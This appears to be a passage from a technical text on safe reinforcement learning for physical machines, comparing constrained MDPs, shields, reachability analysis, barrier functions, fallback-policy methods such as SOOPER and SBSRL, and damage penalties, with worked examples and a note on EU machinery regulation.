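*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a data-center controller from 2018 that took a model-based approach. It varied fan speeds and water flow at random within safe limits, fitted a linear model of how they affected conditions on the server floor, and planned with that model. It started with little or no knowledge of the building and safely cooled a large commercial data center. A linear model can work well here because small changes in cooling have roughly proportional effects near normal temperatures. It is less suited to a walking robot, whose foot may grip at one moment and slip at the next.

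## Methods that limit harm during learning, and what each must know beforehand

An agent that learns on a real machine can avoid some damage if its designers tell it something about the dangers in advance. Methods differ in how much prior knowledge they require and in whether they guarantee safety from the first trial or only once learning has finished.

### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s,a) and a budget d to the usual problem. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost within the budget:

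maximize E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t,a_t) ] ≤ d

Designers then don't have to express harm in units of reward, as the motor's −10 does. But a limit on expected cost still allows harm. Suppose a customer pays 30 for one burst of Fast from a Warm motor, the burst breaks the motor, and each breakage has a cost of 1. Without a limit, the best policy is to run Fast in both states, which from Cool is worth about 28.2 and has a discounted cost of 0.82. With a limit of 0.1, the agent can use this policy on about one motor in eight and treat the others carefully. It then earns about 17 on average, compared with 15.5 if it never breaks a motor. Discounting weakens the limit further. A policy that breaks every motor at step 22 has a discounted cost of 0.9²², or about 0.098, which is within the limit.

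The usual way to solve such problems is to put a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and the program adjusts the price after each run:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [cost − d])

In the example, breaking a Warm motor is the better choice until λ exceeds 15.5, because an intact one is worth 14.5. If λ starts at zero and η = 1, each run of the breaking policy raises λ by 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72 on average. The agent therefore breaks 22 motors before λ exceeds 15.5, even if it immediately finds the best policy for every value of λ. Each careful run then lowers λ by 0.1, so λ soon falls below 15.5 again and another motor breaks. Starting λ at 20 would postpone the first breakage, but an engineer must know something about p and r to tell that 20 is high enough.

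In practice, such methods can exceed their limit even at the end of training. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on simulated robots with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both stayed within the limit on an easy task. But on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, constrained policy optimization ended with 0.96 falls per episode. The robot fell 37,364 times during training, more than twice as often as with ordinary PPO, which had no limit.

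### Shields and reachability

A shield is a program that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to failure. The motor's shield needs only one rule, never to run Fast when Warm. To write it, an engineer must know that this combination can break the motor, but doesn't need to know the chance that a Cool motor warms up or any of the rewards. Q-learning can then learn the other three action values and the optimal policy without breaking the motor.

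The partial model has to be correct and detailed enough. If running a Cool motor Fast also breaks it once in 1,000 times and the model omits this, the shield won't prevent those failures. If the model doesn't distinguish Cool from Warm, the shield must block Fast in both states, even though Fast is the better choice in Cool.

If a machine can't stop at once, blocking only the action that would immediately cause failure comes too late. Suppose a cart is on a track that ends in a drop. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one cell per step or leave it unchanged, and it then moves at the new speed. With five free cells ahead and a speed of 4, the cart is still on the track but already can't avoid the drop. Even if it brakes at every step, it moves 3 cells, then 2, then 1 more, which takes it over the edge.

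Reachability analysis finds such states with dynamic programming. Let Safe(s) be 1 if the machine can avoid failure forever from state s, and 0 if it can't. Then, for every state that is not itself a failure,

Safe(s) = max_a min_s′ Safe(s′)

where the minimum covers every next state that action a could produce. This is the Bellman optimality equation without rewards or discounting, and with the worst next state in place of the average. The program starts by marking every state that has not failed as safe, then sweeps through the states as value iteration does. For the cart, the first sweep rules out a speed of 2 with no free cells left, the second rules out a speed of 3 with two free cells, and the third rules out a speed of 4 with five. With six free cells, a speed of 4 is still safe, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A shield that uses this result brakes in time.

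The calculation requires knowing every possible outcome of every action, including how well the brakes work, but not the exact probabilities. It also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods give strong guarantees but need accurate models and explicit definitions of what is unsafe, so they are hard to apply when a robot handles many objects.

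If the model is uncertain, a learner can require safety under every model that fits its data so far. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, apply this to a machine that is never reset. Each plan must stay within the limits and end in a known safe set under all the plausible models. The machine doesn't have to reach that set, because it can replan on the way. To explore, the learner picks a plan that would reach an unfamiliar state under at least one plausible model. If the machine gets there, it collects new data. If it ends up elsewhere, the difference shows that this model was wrong and helps correct it.

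With high probability, this method stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics well enough in finite time. The designers must supply the initial safe set, the limits, a bound on the noise, and bounds on how complicated the dynamics are and how abruptly they can change. The learner also can't find safe behavior that it could reach only by passing through unsafe behavior. For example, a walking robot that would be stable when running but falls at every speed in between will never learn to run.

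### Barrier functions and CBF-RL

With a control barrier function, an engineer describes the safe set by hand instead of computing it. The function h(q) is positive where the machine is safe and zero at the boundary, where q is a short description of the state, such as the robot's position. The machine must move so that

∇h(q) · v ≥ −α h(q)

where v is its velocity and α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to a post and α is 1 per second, a robot 2 meters away may approach at up to 2 meters per second, and a robot half a meter away at up to 0.5. It slows down as it gets closer and never touches the post.

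A filter based on this condition changes the learner's action as little as possible. Suppose a robot is half a meter from the post, and the learner's action would move it straight towards the post at 1.5 meters per second and sideways at 0.3. The filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed alone. Since there is only one condition to meet, a short formula gives the corrected action, which makes the filter fast enough for thousands of simulated robots at once.

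In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use such a filter only during training in a simulator. They also penalize the learner whenever the filter intervenes, so that it learns to propose safe actions by itself. They first tested this on a simple task where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
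|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter depends on the filter, because nothing discourages the policy from proposing dangerous actions. With the filter off, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the difference between 92.7% for the combination and 91.9% for the penalty alone could easily be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances pushed the agent, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

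Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the physical robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm steps, but it caught its feet and stumbled there when using a policy trained without the barrier function. These demonstrations don't establish how often the robot would fail. The barrier condition provides no guarantee once the filter is off, and the best policy in the simple simulated task failed 7% of the time without the filter.

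The method is called model-free because PPO needs no model of the robot's full dynamics. But an engineer still had to write a barrier function for each task, and each function is a small model of how the robot moves and what can harm it. The one for obstacles treats the robot as a disc that can move in any direction. The one for stairs uses the distance from the swinging foot to the next step, and a formula that relates the foot's motion to the joints.

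### SOOPER: when to hand over to a fallback policy

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues introduced in January 2026, lets the learner act as long as a fallback policy could still keep the total cost within the budget. The designers train the fallback in advance, in a simulator or on logged data, and make it cautious enough to meet the budget under every model they consider plausible.

During learning, the program fits several neural networks to the data, each predicting the next state. Where their predictions differ, the program is uncertain. It uses this to calculate a pessimistic action value for cost:

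Q_cost(s,a) = E[ Σ_k γ^k ( c(s_k,a_k) + κ σ(s_k,a_k) ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

This is the expected cost of taking action a now and following the fallback afterwards, plus a penalty for uncertainty. Here σ measures how much the networks disagree, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The program can learn Q_cost by the same temporal-difference methods as any other action value.

At step t, the learner proposes an action. The machine carries it out only if

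(discounted cost so far) + γ^t Q_cost(s_t,a_t) < d

and otherwise the fallback chooses the action. For example, suppose the budget is 0.1, the machine has used 0.06 of it by step 10, and γ = 0.9. If the proposed action has a pessimistic cost of 0.1, the total is 0.06 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the learner may act. If the pessimistic cost is 0.2, the total is 0.13 and the fallback takes over.

After each episode, the program updates the networks and trains the learner on simulated runs. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the fallback would collect from there. The learner therefore avoids triggering the fallback when it can collect more by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, so that it gathers data where the program is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, Q_cost falls and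 the rule allows more actions.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. The average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards zero if the dynamics are regular enough. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the designers know bounds on how complicated and how steep the dynamics are.

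These bounds let the program generalize from safe actions to new ones. The motor's two speeds are unrelated, so if the fallback only ever ran it on Slow, the penalty for uncertainty could block Fast forever, much as pessimism does when the log contains only Slow. If the speed were continuous and the dynamics smooth, data at 50% speed would greatly reduce uncertainty about 52%, and the learner could then try gradually higher speeds.

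The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, choosing an action 60 times per second. The fallback came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the learner ended with about twice the fallback's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second experiment, with a fallback trained on about ten minutes of real driving, the learner also improved the reward within the budget.

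The car could hit tires and still stay within the budget, because the cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy. A light touch used little of the budget and a fast crash used a lot. This cost suits a toy car and tires, but contact with people would need a different one. The practical version also relies on disagreement among neural networks, which may not capture every error, so the experiments support the method but don't confirm that the proof's assumptions hold.

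### SBSRL: testing a policy in several sampled models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) that penalties for uncertainty can make a learner too cautious. Their method, SBSRL, samples several complete models from those the designers consider possible. The learner may use a policy only if its expected cost in every sampled model is within the budget minus a small safety margin. Suppose the budget is 0.15 and three sampled models predict costs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30. The average is about 0.12, but SBSRL rejects the policy because the third cost exceeds the budget.

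This protects the machine if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues give a number of samples that makes this likely, but it can be very large. Suppose the state has seven variables, the true dynamics are at most 1 unit from the designers' starting model in the proof's measure of distance, and a random draw has a 37% chance of staying close to that starting model in any one variable. The proof then guarantees only that a single draw has at least about a 1 in 36,000 chance of being close to the truth in all seven. At that rate, it takes about 109,000 models to be 95% confident that at least one is close. Their simulations with Gaussian processes, the type of model that the proof covers, used 30. The hardware version used five neural networks, and they state that the theorems don't apply to it.

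SBSRL also requires each policy to be expected to collect a minimum amount of information, instead of adding an exploration bonus. If the policy with the highest predicted reward meets this requirement, the learner uses it. When no safe policy meets it, exploration stops, and the best remaining policy is provably close to the best the learner could have reached safely.

The hardware test also used a race car. An existing safe policy first collected 25,000 real transitions, and the car then learned over 75 episodes, with three repetitions. Its reward rose above that of the starting policy, and its cost stayed within a budget that allowed minor contact with the tires. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training. The hardware test did not include a direct comparison with SOOPER. Both experiments report averages over a few repetitions, so single runs could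 have exceeded the budget even when the average did not.

Both methods learn in episodes, so someone has to return the car to its starting point. Both also need a good deal of prior knowledge because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumptions about the dynamics.

### Recovery controllers and damage penalties

SafeExplorer, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, is designed to reduce falls but does not guarantee preventing them. The designers define a safe region by how high and how upright the robot's body is. When the robot leaves the region, a separate recovery controller takes over and tries to return it to a standing position. In RECAP, people play a similar role by taking over from a failing robot. SafeExplorer's results come entirely from simulation.

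The takeovers complicate learning because the data come from two controllers, while PPO normally treats every action as the learner's own. The recovery controller doesn't depend on the learner's weights θ, so its terms drop out of the policy gradient, just as the transition probabilities do. SafeExplorer therefore sums only over the steps on which the learner acted, but counts the rewards from all steps. It also trains the learner to imitate the recovery controller, but only when the recovery succeeded.

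| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction counting the recovery controller's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is a fairer comparison when the recovery controller must first be trained. On Ant, it implies that training the controller took about 18,000 falls, far more than still occurred in the main training with the controller in place. The same controller can be reused in several training runs, which spreads those falls across them. A poor controller can be worse than none, and on another simulated robot, weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO had without one.

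OopsieVerse, by Balaji and colleagues, addresses a different gap. Household simulators usually score a robot only on whether it completes the task. A widely used robot model, NVIDIA's GR00T, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4%. OopsieVerse gives every object a health value that starts at 100 and falls when the object suffers too much force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, the damage at each step is

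damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

where the threshold and the rate Λ depend on the object. If an object's threshold is 20 and its Λ is 0.5, a load of 50 takes away 15 points of health. For reinforcement learning, the program subtracts the total damage, multiplied by a weight, from the task reward.

With this penalty, the share of attempts that completed the task safely rose from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box, from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from almost zero to over 80% for placing a plate. These results are also from simulation. Balaji and colleagues tested some policies on a real arm, where unsafe behavior fell from 75% to 15% of trials, but those policies had learned by imitating demonstrations with little damage, not from the penalty.

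The penalty doesn't prevent damage during learning. The agent has to break plates to learn that breaking them is bad, which is harmless only because the plates are simulated. Someone also has to set the thresholds for each object, and if a threshold is wrong, the robot learns to be careful with the wrong things.

### Does safety from the first trial require part of the model?

| Method | What the designers must know or supply | What it promises during learning |
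|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multipliers | A cost signal and a budget | Nothing |
| Shield | Which actions can lead to failure, and where | No failures |
| Reachability | Every possible outcome of every action, and which states are failures | No failures |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A safe set to return to, limits, and bounds on the dynamics and noise | No violations, with high probability, without resets |
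| Barrier function | A safety function and a simple model of motion | No failures while the filter is on |
| SOOPER | A safe fallback policy, and bounds on the dynamics | Expected cost within budget, with high probability |
| SBSRL | A starting model with bounded error, and at least one policy that is safe for all such errors | Expected cost within budget, with high probability |
| SafeExplorer | A safe region and a recovery controller | Fewer falls, but no fixed limit |
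| OopsieVerse | A simulator, and damage thresholds for each object | Nothing beyond keeping the damage in simulation |

Every method in the table that promises to limit harm from the first trial needs some information about what actions lead to. Suppose a learner's first action is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The guarantee has to hold in every environment the designers have not ruled out, so they must have ruled out every environment in which that action is more dangerous. This requires information about p, because the chance that an action leads to disaster is part of p. If the designers rule nothing out, the learner can avoid traps only by luck, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

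Limiting harm during learning can require only a small part of the information in p. For the motor, the one rule in its shield is enough. In the earlier example with 10,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of p has a billion entries, while a list of permitted actions has 100,000 and a fallback policy has 10,000.

A critic could object that a fallback policy isn't a model. It contains no probabilities, and an operator may trust it after years of use without being able to predict any next state. If any justified trust counts as part of the model, the claim is true by definition and has no engineering content. This is a good objection to using the word "model". Under the memory criterion, a learner with a fallback policy can still be model-free.

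But the designers need a reason to trust the fallback, and a good record may not cover the states the learner reaches. Suppose an operator has always run a motor Slow, starting from Cool. The motor has never broken, but it has also never been Warm. If a learner tries Fast and the motor warms up, the fallback, Slow, must work in a state where nobody has used it. Whether Slow is safe there depends on p, and the operator's record has no data from that state. Testing can provide the data, but ruling out a rare failure takes thousands of trials. The designers therefore need to know what the fallback will do in every state the learner might reach, though they don't need a model they can plan with.

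European law requires something similar of manufacturers. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current directive in January 2027, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The regulation forbids changes to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, explicitly including those made during a learning phase. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An independent body must assess any part that performs a safety function and keeps learning. A fixed fallback policy and a fixed budget would fit these rules fairly easily. SOOPER's cost estimate would be harder to approve because it determines when the fallback takes over and changes after every episode.
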